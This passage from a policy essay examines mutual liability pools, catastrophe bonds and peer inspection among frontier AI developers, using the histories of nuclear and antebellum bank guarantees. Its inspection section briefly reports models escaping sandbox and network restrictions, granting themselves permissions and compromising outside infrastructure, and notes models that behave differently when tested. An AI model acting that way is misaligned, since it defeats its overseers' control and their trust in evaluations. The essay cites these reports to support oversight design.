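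Trout reports prices of 6% to 10% of the amount insured per year, so $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The example pool has about a 6% chance of a disaster each year, so $30 million would only just meet a reinsurer's expected losses, and the pool would probably have to pay more. The $500 million would pay for 2% of the residual loss.

### What catastrophe bonds could add

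The trust behind a catastrophe bond already holds the cash, so the main drawback is the yearly coupon that developers pay investors. AI Frontiers sets this at five to seven times the expected yearly loss. The markup is high because nobody can estimate the risk confidently. If the expected yearly loss were 2% of the money in the trust, the coupon would be 10% to 14%.

A bond that paid out after a disaster at any member of the example pool would have an expected loss of about 6%, and the same formula gives a coupon of 30% to 42%. Investors might accept a smaller markup when the expected loss is higher, but the members would still pay far more than they expected to get back.

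AI Frontiers estimates that the first bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. It assumes that five developers would each spend about $10 million a year on coupons, and divides the $50 million total by 10% to 14%. The estimate is therefore based on what developers might spend and doesn't measure how much investors would lend. Anthropic could easily afford more than $10 million, since its revenue in the third quarter alone was about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a fifth of the example pool's residual loss.

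Investors might be less willing than this suggests. They like bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes partly because these disasters have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. That would cost them money in ordinary years, so they might want an even higher coupon.

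The contract must also define the disaster that triggers a payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a certain amount of resources, would be quick, but the event might cause little harm, or a catastrophe might occur without it. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, though someone would have to add up the losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that no suitable measure for AI exists yet. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, a technical failure that moves the money into escrow and a court judgment that releases it.

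A bond would be most useful to a pool of developers as a small layer of immediate cash. It could pay hospitals' emergency costs, for example, while the members raised the rest.

### A $100 billion disaster

Trout and colleagues say that private insurance markets could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. The example pool's $25 billion falls within that range. But Trout and colleagues also describe a worst case with roughly $100 billion of direct damage. After the pool paid its $25 billion, victims would still be $25 billion short if the responsible firm could pay $50 billion, as in the opening example, and $65 billion short if it could pay only $10 billion.

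To cover the whole residual loss, the five survivors would each need to pay $10 billion in the first case and $18 billion in the second. Anthropic could afford either sum now. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus what it has since raised from investors, total about $237 billion before fees. The $18 billion payment would be less than 8% of that total but more than the company's third-quarter revenue.

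However, its purchase and lease commitments are several times larger, so the company could pay a large bill from its cash and then struggle to meet them if investors stopped funding it.

Anthropic's reported profits and losses are a poor guide to what it could pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of this was an accounting charge, because the company's rise in value also raised the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss was only $693 million, according to Financial Express, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. On that evidence, Anthropic could pay its expected $250 million a year fairly comfortably, but would have to use savings or new borrowing to pay a bill of $10 billion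 or more.

OpenAI's ability to pay is less clear. The Paypers cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion. At that rate, $10 billion would be more than ten weeks' revenue, and OpenAI may already need most of its revenue for computing power and staff. The pool's capacity would depend heavily on its weaker members, even if the richest member could pay several times its own cap.

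The members' bills would also leave out most of the economic damage. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years, as businesses stopped using AI and investors withdrew. Courts often reject claims from people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so the pool's members might never be liable for much of this loss.

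Even the developers' entire market value would not cover still larger disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, based on the shares then outstanding. Six companies of that value would together be worth $7.8 trillion, less than half the pandemic's estimated cost. Their shares would also probably lose much of their value before anyone could sell them.

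## Would sharing losses make developers watch each other or grow careless?

Friedman expects developers that share each other's losses to monitor one another. But monitoring reduces the danger only if they can see what a rival is doing, judge how dangerous it is and penalize the rival for continuing. A member of the example pool might worry about a rival's new agent but have no access to it before release, no agreed way to measure its risk and no power to delay it.

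Sharing losses could also create moral hazard, particularly if rivals start to pay early.

### Who would pay for the monitoring?

Each member of the example pool has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the other five $5 billion each. If close monitoring of one member, F, cut its chance to 0.6%, each of the other five would save 0.4% of $5 billion, or $20 million a year on average. Together they would save $100 million a year.

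If the monitoring cost $60 million a year, it would be worth buying for the five as a group. But a member that bought it alone would spend $60 million to save $20 million, while the other four gained $80 million without paying, which economists call free-riding. No member acting alone would spend more than $20 million a year on watching F, and each might spend less, hoping that another member would do it.

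A jointly funded inspector solves this problem because members can easily check whether a rival has paid its share, but not whether it has been watching the others. Each of the five would contribute $12 million and come out $8 million ahead. The pool would have to make the contribution a condition of membership, because if two members refused to pay, the other three would owe $20 million each and gain nothing. If a third refused, the last two would lose money and probably stop paying.

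An inspector that achieved the same reduction at all six developers would save each member $100 million a year, so the pool could spend up to $600 million a year on it. The inspector could also examine each model once and report to every member, whereas five rivals might each demand access.

Bengt Holmström analysed a more general version of the problem in a 1982 paper on teams. When people share the results of joint work and nobody can observe individual effort, each bears the full burden of working harder but receives only part of the benefit. He showed that no way of dividing the results entirely among the members gives all of them the right incentive. An outsider can help by taking money from the whole team when the results fall short. Members of an AI pool could, for example, leave deposits with a government agency that would keep them if the pool missed an agreed safety standard. The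 agency could not return the forfeited deposits to the members, because the group would then lose nothing by failing.

Even with well-funded monitoring, developers would still have a large commercial incentive to release models quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would bring in a tenth as much, delaying it by a week would cost about $130 million in revenue, more than F's five rivals would save in a year from the reduction in F's risk.

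Even without a pool, developers would suffer from a rival's disaster, a danger that Trout compares to Three Mile Island. If a disaster at F reduced the value of a $1 trillion rival by 5%, the rival's shareholders would lose $50 billion, ten times their company's bill from the pool. A developer that does little to prevent a $50 billion loss might not do much more to prevent a $55 billion one. The case for a pool is therefore stronger if the pool also gives members the right to inspect and penalise each other. Partly because of the history of nuclear power, Trout doubts that collective liability for residual losses would be enough.

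### Farmers who cosign each other's loans

Much of the theory of peer monitoring comes from lending to poor farmers. *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) discusses the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which made loans averaging about $70 to self-formed groups of about five farmers. The members were jointly responsible for repayment, and members without a loan could not borrow until the group had repaid its existing loans. About 2% of the bank's loans defaulted, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders.

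In Stiglitz's model, a borrower chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and the bank cannot see which. The safe project has the higher average return. But if the risky project would bankrupt the borrower by failing, the borrower would not have to repay the loan in that case, and so may still prefer it. A judgment-proof developer has a similar incentive to take risks.

The bank therefore offers a larger loan at a lower interest rate if a neighbour cosigns it, promising to pay a limited sum if the borrower defaults. Two neighbours who cosign each other's loans choose their projects together, and the penalty for default makes safe projects more attractive to them as a pair. Each bears a risk that the bank could bear more easily, but Stiglitz shows that the borrowers can still be better off. Hal Varian, also in 1990, examined how lenders and employers can use what group members know about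 each other.

AI developers match some of Stiglitz's assumptions. They would form a small group, and caps would limit what each could owe. But Stiglitz also assumes that neighbours learn about each other with almost no effort, because they live close together. A developer cannot see a rival's unreleased models or the permissions it gives to agents on its own computers. Stiglitz also notes that people who share only a little risk may monitor each other only a little.

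His neighbours also cooperate against the bank. If they both preferred risky projects, they would agree not to report each other. Developers might do the same if racing ahead were profitable for all of them and most of the harm would fall on the public.

Stiglitz assumes that defaults are independent, but says that correlated defaults would strengthen his result. This is probably because a cosigner who has also gone bankrupt does not have to pay, which makes cosigning less of a burden. In an AI pool, the victims would bear the losses that bankrupt members did not pay, as they would if two members of the example pool failed together.

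Monitoring also has to be good enough to justify the extra cover. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991), by Richard Arnott and Stiglitz, considers people who have ordinary insurance and also promise to help their friends and relatives after a loss. If the friends know no more than the insurer about each other's care, their help does harm, because it covers some of the loss that the insurer left with the policyholder to encourage care. The arrangement is beneficial if the friends can observe each other's care perfectly.

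AI developers fall between these cases. Their engineers understand the technology better than most insurers, but they may see no more of a rival's private work than an insurer would. A pool without inspection rights would therefore resemble the harmful case if it covered losses that an outside insurer had deliberately left the developer to bear.

### When rivals start to pay

Suppose F has $50 billion and causes $75 billion of damage, leaving the example pool's usual residual loss of $25 billion. A safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.6%. The table shows the value of that safeguard under different payment rules, assuming no caps on what rivals owe.

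| When rivals start to pay | F pays | Rivals pay | Yearly value of the safeguard to F's shareholders | Yearly value to rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After F has paid everything it can | $50 billion | $25 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| After F has paid 60% of what it can | $30 billion | $45 billion | $120 million | $180 million |
| After F has paid $20 billion | $20 billion | $55 billion | $80 million | $220 million |
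| After F has paid $1 billion | $1 billion | $74 billion | $4 million | $296 million |

The safeguard is worth $300 million a year in total under every rule, but the earlier rivals start paying, the more of that value goes to companies that do not control the danger. If the safeguard cost $150 million a year, F would adopt it under the first rule and reject it under the others. Its rivals could offer to share the cost, but they would have to agree on how to split it, and each would prefer the others to pay.

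But if each rival's payment were capped at $5 billion and F remained liable for the rest, F would lose its whole $50 billion in a $75 billion disaster under any of the rules. An early trigger would then mainly weaken F's incentive to prevent smaller disasters. If the damage were $40 billion, F could pay for all of it, and the safeguard would be worth $160 million a year to its shareholders. If rivals started to pay after the first $20 billion, that value would fall to $80 million, and the victims would be no better off.

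The industry pool that Stetler proposes for recurring losses has this problem on a smaller scale. If six developers split every claim equally, a company that prevented $1 million of claims would save only about $167,000 itself. The pool would need to charge more to members with more claims, and frequent claims would give it the data to do so.

Friedman's exhaustion rule largely avoids this moral hazard, but it also gives F a financial reason to hold fewer assets. If F paid $40 billion to its shareholders before the disaster, its rivals would owe $65 billion and the safeguard would be worth only $40 million a year to F. Trout notes that researchers have documented "looting" among firms whose liabilities come due years later. A pool with an exhaustion rule would need to require minimum assets or guarantees from parent companies.

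The loans Friedman proposes would restore part of F's incentive under an earlier trigger. Suppose F paid the first $20 billion and expected to repay its rivals $15 billion of the $30 billion it kept. The safeguard would then be worth $140 million a year to F's shareholders, up from $80 million without the loans but still less than under an exhaustion trigger.

Friedman's discount for safer companies could also be valuable. In the example pool, a member whose share of its rivals' losses fell from 20% to 15% would save $62.5 million a year on average. But his formula is based on size, so better testing would not earn a member that discount.

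### Does recklessness make rivals more watchful?

Friedman makes the bolder claim that moral hazard could partly work in the scheme's favour. Judgment-proof companies already take risks at the public's expense, and his law would shift some of that expense to their rivals. If rivals thought a company had become more reckless, they would have more reason to restrain it.

Carelessness by one developer does give its rivals more reason to monitor it. If F became careless and its yearly chance of disaster rose from 1% to 2%, each rival's expected cost from F would double to $100 million a year. Monitoring that removed 40% of the danger would then be worth $40 million a year to each rival, up from $20 million.

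But F's chance of disaster would then be 1.2%, still higher than before it became careless. To restore the original level, rivals would have to notice the change and then remove half of the danger through monitoring. Because their payments are capped, members of the example pool would also owe nothing more once the residual loss passed $25 billion. The agreement would therefore give them no more financial reason to stop F from causing a $100 billion loss than a smaller one that also reached their caps.

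Friedman's claim is more persuasive as a comparison with the present. The future victims of an AI disaster are scattered and mostly do not know they will be victims, so they cannot monitor developers. Even imperfect monitoring by five expert companies could be an improvement.

### What an inspector could examine

Four kinds of evidence would be especially useful to an AI mutual:

- **Evaluations:** inspectors could repeat a sample of a developer's safety tests on an unreleased model and check whether the results matched its report. They could also look for signs that the model had learned the test questions during training or behaved differently when it recognised a test.
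- **Security:** inspectors could try to steal a dummy copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and check who had access to the real ones.
- **Internal deployment:** inspectors could examine what agents can do on the developer's own systems, who reviews their work and how quickly staff can shut them down.
- **Incidents:** members could report near misses as well as accidents, so that the mutual could warn others with similar systems.

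A model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, before any customer does. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have circumvented "network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software) and given themselves permissions. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* reports that systems from several leading developers escaped controlled tests and compromised outside infrastructure. A rival that could test only public products would miss such events unless the developer disclosed them.

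Periodic visits would not be enough, since a developer can change a model or an agent's permissions between them. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem when they relied on yearly questionnaires. According to Trout, they now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already have much of the information. An AI mutual could require automatic alerts when a member gave its agents new permissions. But a developer might still hide a model. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, which argues for self-regulation like the nuclear industry's, concedes that algorithms are harder for inspectors to count than nuclear materials and that model weights are easier to hide than nuclear plants.

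In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document does not name the auditors or specify their tests. The accord also has each developer's own board oversee the auditors' reports, whereas a mutual could require the developer to give them to an inspector working for the companies that would share the developer's losses.

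AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers without money at stake have too little reason to be accurate, while an insurer pays if it overlooks a danger. This is a good argument for letting the mutual choose the auditor, but it fits an outside insurer better, because developers would own the mutual and so would collectively hire their own auditor. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. That would protect the auditor from pressure by one member, such as F, but not from pressure by all the members when they share an interest.

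### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Accurate premiums could provide much of the incentive that Friedman expects from peer pressure. In the example pool, a fair premium for F's residual loss would be $250 million a year at a 1% risk and $150 million at 0.6%. If the mutual charged these premiums in advance, the safeguard would save F $100 million in premiums, in addition to the $200 million it is worth in protecting F's own assets. F would then have reason to spend up to $300 million on the safeguard, even without persuasion from rivals. A purely retrospective scheme cannot give F this incentive, because F would have no money left to pay the premium after its own disaster.

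The price would also matter if F's managers were overconfident. If they believed the yearly chance of disaster was only 0.1%, they would value the same proportional reduction at $20 million for their own assets, not $200 million. They could still save the $100 million if the premium were based on the mutual's estimate.

Getting the estimate right is much harder. Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of operating a reactor. The most recent government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate, even though they had very little loss data when they set their prices.

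AI may be less predictable than nuclear reactors. In a newsletter essay on insurance and AI liability, Aashish Reddy argues that nuclear insurers benefited from fairly stable designs, physical limits on how reactors could fail, and earlier incidents that helped them check their risk models. By contrast, an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the next one may have abilities nobody has tested.

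Trout notes that people can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which they cannot do with a reactor. Insurers already use simulated tests to price some AI policies, which the Hindustan Times says amounts to an audit of the technology. Large numbers of tests can reveal common failures but are less informative about rare ones. If an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 10,000. If customers then gave the agent 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail dangerously almost 1,000 times a day. The insurer would also have to estimate how many of those failures would become disasters, and judge whether the agent behaved in the tests as it would in real use.

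Insurers have done worst with risks they overlooked. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, standard commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price uncertain risks reasonably well once they recognise them, so an AI mutual would need people whose job was to imagine new kinds of failure.

He also cites cyber insurance, where claims in 2017 came to 32.4% of premiums despite NotPetya, a cyberattack that cost insurers $3 billion. This is evidence that insurers charged enough overall, but they could still have mispriced individual customers. Many small pricing errors can cancel out across thousands of customers, but in a pool of six, a large error about one member could ruin the mutual's finances.

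Even where the mutual could not price a risk precisely, it could provide a second opinion. Trout describes the unilateralist's curse, in which a disaster becomes more likely as more developers decide separately, even if they all mean well. If six developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 47%. If every release also needed approval from an independent reviewer with the same 10% error rate, the chance of a dangerous release would fall to about 6%. The improvement would be smaller if developers and reviewers had the same blind spots, which is likely if the reviewers came from the same few companies.

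### Penalties

Members also need a penalty they are willing to use. *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) describes a 1995 finding by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that joint loans can reduce moral hazard if borrowers face a credible threat of severe enough social penalties for default. Villagers who depend on each other for help and friendship may already face such a threat, but AI developers would need to write penalties into a contract.

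A surcharge is the easiest to apply. If F failed an inspection, the mutual could raise F's annual premium of $250 million by 40%, or $100 million. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, this would be less than 0.2% of yearly sales. F might pay it and carry on, so the surcharge would need to rise quickly until F fixed the problem.

A higher retention would make F pay more of a claim before the mutual contributed. If the mutual covered losses from the first few million dollars upward, raising F's retention from $100 million to $1 billion would cost F another $900 million after a large accident. But this penalty would have no effect in a pool that paid only residual losses, because F would already have to pay everything it could.

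Refusing a claim has a similar weakness. An ordinary insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder that lied about its precautions, and a solvent policyholder must then compensate the victims itself. If F had no money left, the victims would bear the loss, while F's shareholders would lose nothing more. A mutual meant to protect the public should therefore pay the victims and then seek repayment from F, although it might recover very little.

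The threat of having a claim refused might also make developers less open. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that insurers now ask for test results and descriptions of how people supervise AI systems. An insurer may later treat these answers as binding promises and use them to deny a claim. A developer that feared this might describe its precautions vaguely, which would make inspection harder. The mutual could reduce this fear by refusing claims or recovering payments only when a developer deliberately concealed something, not when it gave an honest answer that turned out to be wrong.

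Conditions on cover would take effect before a disaster. For example, the mutual could tell F not to give an agent access to payment systems until F had fixed a particular weakness. The mutual would need a way to check, and F would need a reason to comply, but the penalty would not depend on F having money left after a disaster.

If F refused, the other members could expel it. Under a voluntary contract, they would then owe nothing for its future disasters, but they would also lose their right to inspect it. If another member later caused a disaster, only four companies would be left to pay, and the pool could raise $20 billion instead of $25 billion. Expulsion would be a strong threat if F needed the cover to operate or to win customers. Otherwise it might mainly remove the riskiest developer from supervision.

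### Inspecting a competitor

Engineers on loan from member companies could help the mutual understand new models, but they would have divided loyalties. An engineer from A who inspected F's next model might learn how F trained it, then return to A to work on a competing one. Even if the engineer kept F's secrets, F might not believe it and would be reluctant to cooperate.

A might also profit if its engineers wrote a harsh report on F. Suppose an inspection delayed F's new model by a month and moved $500 million of profit to the other five members. Each would gain $100 million on average, five times what it would save in a year from the reduction in F's risk. The members could therefore have a stronger financial reason to hold back a safe competitor than to find a real danger. They might also inspect each other leniently, because F's engineers could be inspecting A's model next year.

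A rival might even gain from F's collapse. If F's former customers brought the rival $6 billion of extra profit, it would be better off despite its $5 billion bill. If the disaster frightened customers away from AI, the rival would lose business as well as having to pay the bill. Members would therefore have the strongest reason to prevent disasters that the public would blame on the whole industry, and might care less about failures that looked like one company's incompetence.

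The mutual could reduce these conflicts by employing permanent inspectors who owned no shares in the developers. Engineers from A could help design the tests without seeing F's results. Inspectors could work on F's premises and tell other members only whether F had passed, how its risk had changed and what it had to fix. F could appeal to an outside panel if it thought rivals were using a safety rule to delay it. Antitrust law would also limit what members could tell each other.

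With these protections, the developers would rely on a specialist inspector, much as an outside insurer would, instead of watching each other directly. The mutual would still have an advantage if its members gave the inspector better access or expertise, and the members would share the losses if the inspector missed something.

### What members might agree to hide

Members would sometimes have too little conflict with each other. They all gain from learning about a dangerous fault before a disaster, but afterwards they may all gain from keeping the evidence out of court.

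Suppose F has caused the example pool's usual $25 billion residual loss, and an investigation finds evidence of negligence that would raise the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each of the other five would then expect to pay $4 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Reporting the evidence honestly would therefore cost each of them $1.5 billion on average, far more than the $20 million a year they might save by preventing a similar accident.

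Companies would be tempted to withhold information from the incident reviews that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose. Information is already withheld in cyber insurance, where, according to Trout, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. The National Law Review advises businesses to treat records of their AI safeguards and testing as future evidence in court. Careful companies might respond by improving their safeguards, but others might keep fewer records.

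Trout sees disclosure laws and clearer liability as the only real remedy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to report their safeguards to the government and protects whistleblowers. If members had to report serious incidents to a regulator as well as to the mutual, they could not hide one just by agreeing among themselves.

The members might also agree to charge themselves too little. If the mutual halved its premiums, each member of the example pool would save $125 million a year. The pool would still have about a 55% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and during that time the lower price would look correct. The managers who approved it might have left before a claim revealed that it was too low.

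An outside rating agency could object to the low premiums, and a law could require the mutual to keep a good rating. A reinsurer that covered part of the losses would have a more direct reason to check the prices, because it would pay for the members' mistakes without sharing the savings from low premiums.

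## Has shared liability made rivals police each other in other industries?

Companies in several industries already have to pay when a rival fails, so their history can test Friedman's prediction that they will watch each other. The two easiest examples to cite in its support both have weaknesses. US nuclear operators set up an inspection body after Three Mile Island, but they had stronger reasons than shared liability to inspect each other. American banks guaranteed each other's debts before the Civil War, but much of the evidence from them comes from one small group in Indiana.

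### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant and compare it with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, but it cannot fine an operator or close a reactor.

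Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of what managers feared but cannot show how safe the plants would have been without INPO. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades, but the decline is hard to attribute to INPO because every US nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC, the federal regulator, tightened its own rules in the same period.

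INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show in more detail how much peer inspectors could do. Austin (1988), writing for the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, listing three years of warnings.

In December 1984 inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then met him privately the following April. In October 1986 the inspectors found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

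On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the previous months. Some had reportedly played video games at work.

INPO had not discovered this. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional, reported it to the NRC after the company's managers failed to solve the problem. INPO had recognised that the plant was badly run more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company fix it. It had even improved the plant's rating five months before the shutdown.

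INPO had more influence once the NRC had acted. Its inspectors gave the plant the lowest rating again in September 1987. In January 1988 Pate told a committee of the company's board that senior managers were responsible for problems they had blamed on the operators. He also asked the company to show his letter to the NRC's leaders and the plant's co-owners. By the end of the month Philadelphia Electric had hired 29 people from outside, twelve of them managers or supervisors, and was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business. Trout, relying on Rees, says INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking ignored warnings to the board and the NRC.

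Pate also wanted the letter to go to NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer for damage to their own plants. As a condition of cover, Philadelphia Electric had agreed in November 1984 to let NEIL see every INPO evaluation. Trout notes that NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO. Operators who shared NEIL's losses therefore had an insurer that could see whether a member was ignoring INPO's inspectors. But Pate's letter mentions no higher premium and no threat to withdraw cover, even though the plant had twice received the lowest rating. NEIL may have applied pressure privately, but the letter is much better evidence that NEIL received the information than that it used it.

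### Did retrospective premiums create INPO?

Reddy claims that operators founded INPO partly because they realised that someone else's negligence could leave them owing retrospective premiums. This is possible, but the timing and the amounts suggest that the premiums mattered little.

Congress created retrospective premiums for nuclear operators in 1975, but the operators had no inspection body of their own for another four years. They founded INPO after an accident that never came close to triggering a premium. Until 1988, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for one accident.

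The expected cost was smaller still. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by an advocacy group that investigates the US government, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency saw about a 50% chance of another severe accident within twenty years. That is about 3.4% a year. If every severe accident had triggered the full premium, an operator would still have expected to pay only about $170,000 a year per reactor. Even the full premium was tiny compared with the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island.

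Fear for the industry's reputation fits the timing better, because the accident had just made the public doubt every plant. Fear of regulation also fits, since an industry that inspected itself could hope to avoid stricter government rules. POGO argues that the NRC was too weak to frighten anyone, and quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. But that same year the NRC shut down Peach Bottom after INPO's warnings had failed to fix the plant's problems. Companies may have feared the NRC's eventual intervention even if its everyday supervision was lax.

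Trout's 2024 paper, which favours the nuclear model, also attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The nuclear industry is therefore good evidence that competitors' engineers can inspect each other's plants and that an insurer can require them to, but weak evidence that the prospect of a retrospective premium after a disaster would make competitors start inspecting each other.

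### Banks that guaranteed each other's debts

People have hoped that shared losses would discipline rivals since at least 1829, when Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman, proposed that New York State adopt the first American scheme to insure banks' debts. He modeled it on the Hong merchants of Canton, who held special charters to trade with foreigners and were liable for one another's debts. American banks at the time issued their own paper notes, which people used as money, so a bank failure could make people's cash worthless.

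New York adopted a weaker version, the Safety Fund. Each member bank paid 0.5% of its capital a year until it had paid 3%, and the fund paid the creditors of failed banks. In 1834, Indiana chose a mutual guarantee instead. If a member failed and its own assets and shareholders could not cover its debts, the other members had to pay the rest, with no fixed limit. Ohio in 1845 and Iowa in 1858 adopted similar guarantees that covered only banknotes, and both states kept a fund to reimburse the members that had paid. Members were called branches of a state bank, but each was an independent bank with its own shareholders.

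The table compares the three most informative schemes. Its sources are FDIC (2024), a history of deposit insurance by the US agency that now provides it; Golembe and Warburton's *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States* (1958); and Clement's *An Antebellum Lesson* (2010).

| | New York | Indiana | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 91 at the peak in 1839 | 13 for most of the period | About 34 |
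| What survivors owed after a failure | At most 0.5% of their capital a year | The failed bank's unpaid debts | The failed bank's notes |
| Supervisors | Usually three commissioners at first, later state officials | A board with one director from each bank, plus state appointees | A board with one member from each bank |
| When supervisors could act against a bank | If it was insolvent or had broken the law, by applying to a court | Also if it was badly managed or disobeyed the board | Also if it disobeyed the board |
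| Failures | Eleven in the three years to 1842, and others later | None | Four |

Until 1837 New York's banks chose two of the three bank commissioners, and any three member banks could demand an extra inspection of another bank. But a bank could take dangerous risks for years without becoming insolvent or breaking the law, and the commissioners could not close it for that. The commissioners also could not own bank shares, which kept them impartial but meant they lost nothing when a bank failed.

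Indiana's board could close a bank for mismanagement, and the bank had no right of appeal. The board received monthly accounts, inspected each bank twice a year, and could restrict the banks' lending and dividends. Most of the board's members came from banks that would have to pay for a failure.

Creditors also did better under mutual guarantees. In Ohio, the surviving banks redeemed in full the notes of all four banks that failed there. When four New York banks failed in 1841, their creditors claimed more than $1.7 million from a fund that held $572,000. The state had to issue nearly $1 million of bonds, and the last creditors waited until 1847 to be paid. Noteholders who needed money sooner commonly sold at a discount of 30% to 50%.

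### How much does Indiana prove?

In *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, the economist Warren Weber (2011) argues that the schemes controlled moral hazard to the extent that members had both the power to restrain each other and a reason to do it, and he attributes Indiana's record to this combination. He calculated how much of its capital an average bank would lose if another average member failed. Clement reports that the loss was roughly 20% in Indiana and 5% in Ohio, which had more banks to share the cost and guaranteed only their notes. In New York, a bank could not have owed more than 0.5% of its capital a year.

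Charles Calomiris, another economist, reached a similar conclusion in 1990. He found that state-run insurance funds encouraged risk-taking, while private mutual schemes whose members monitored each other generally controlled it better, according to *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* (Goodspeed, 2017).

Golembe and Warburton credit Indiana's excellent supervision. This fits Weber's explanation, since directors whose own banks would have to pay had good reason to supervise well. But it leaves open whether equally powerful supervisors with no money at stake could have done the same.

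Indiana's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The authorities used financial aid to keep open one member bank that was in serious difficulty, and Ohio rescued six. Until 1851, every bank in Indiana belonged to the scheme. A bank that the board closed would have lost a valuable business with little competition, so it had reason to be cautious whether or not its peers were watching.

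Luck may have helped too. Ohio had four failures among about 34 banks in eighteen years, or roughly one for every 150 years that a bank operated. At that rate, Indiana's thirteen banks would have had about two failures between 1834 and 1857, with a one-in-seven chance of none. That chance would be lower if the calculation included the successor scheme, which ran until 1865. Indiana's banks also survived a long depression that ended before Ohio's scheme began. Still, thirteen banks are too few to show that Indiana's rules worked much better than Ohio's.

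Weber found that outside Indiana, insured banks failed about as often as uninsured chartered banks, or somewhat more often. In Indiana, Golembe and Warburton report, 69 of the 70 banks that got into serious difficulty were outside the mutual guarantee. But Indiana's uninsured banks included many "free banks", which opened in the 1850s under looser entry rules, so the difference may have been due more to those rules than to monitoring.

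Goodspeed tried to reduce this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar. He found that the longer a county had mutual insurance covering all of a bank's debts, the more likely its banks were to fail in normal years. Where the insurance covered only notes, banks were more likely to fail in crisis years the longer the county had been covered. Longer coverage was also associated with lower reserves and larger withdrawals of deposits during the panic of 1857.

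This is the most serious statistical challenge to the favourable view of mutual guarantees, but the first result is puzzling because no members failed in Indiana, the only state whose mutual guarantee covered all debts. The failures in covered counties must therefore have been at other banks, perhaps the free banks that operated alongside the members. If so, the finding is weak evidence on whether members controlled each other. The results for Ohio and Iowa are harder to dismiss. The economist James Hartley also disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa succeeded.

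The evidence that mutual guarantees paid creditors is stronger than the evidence that they made banks safer. The payments also depended on most members staying solvent. Michigan had a fund like New York's, but it paid creditors nothing when all but one of its member banks closed within three years during the depression that began in 1837. Indiana's banks, like almost every other bank in the country, had to stop exchanging their notes for coin in May 1837.

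### When member-owned funds failed

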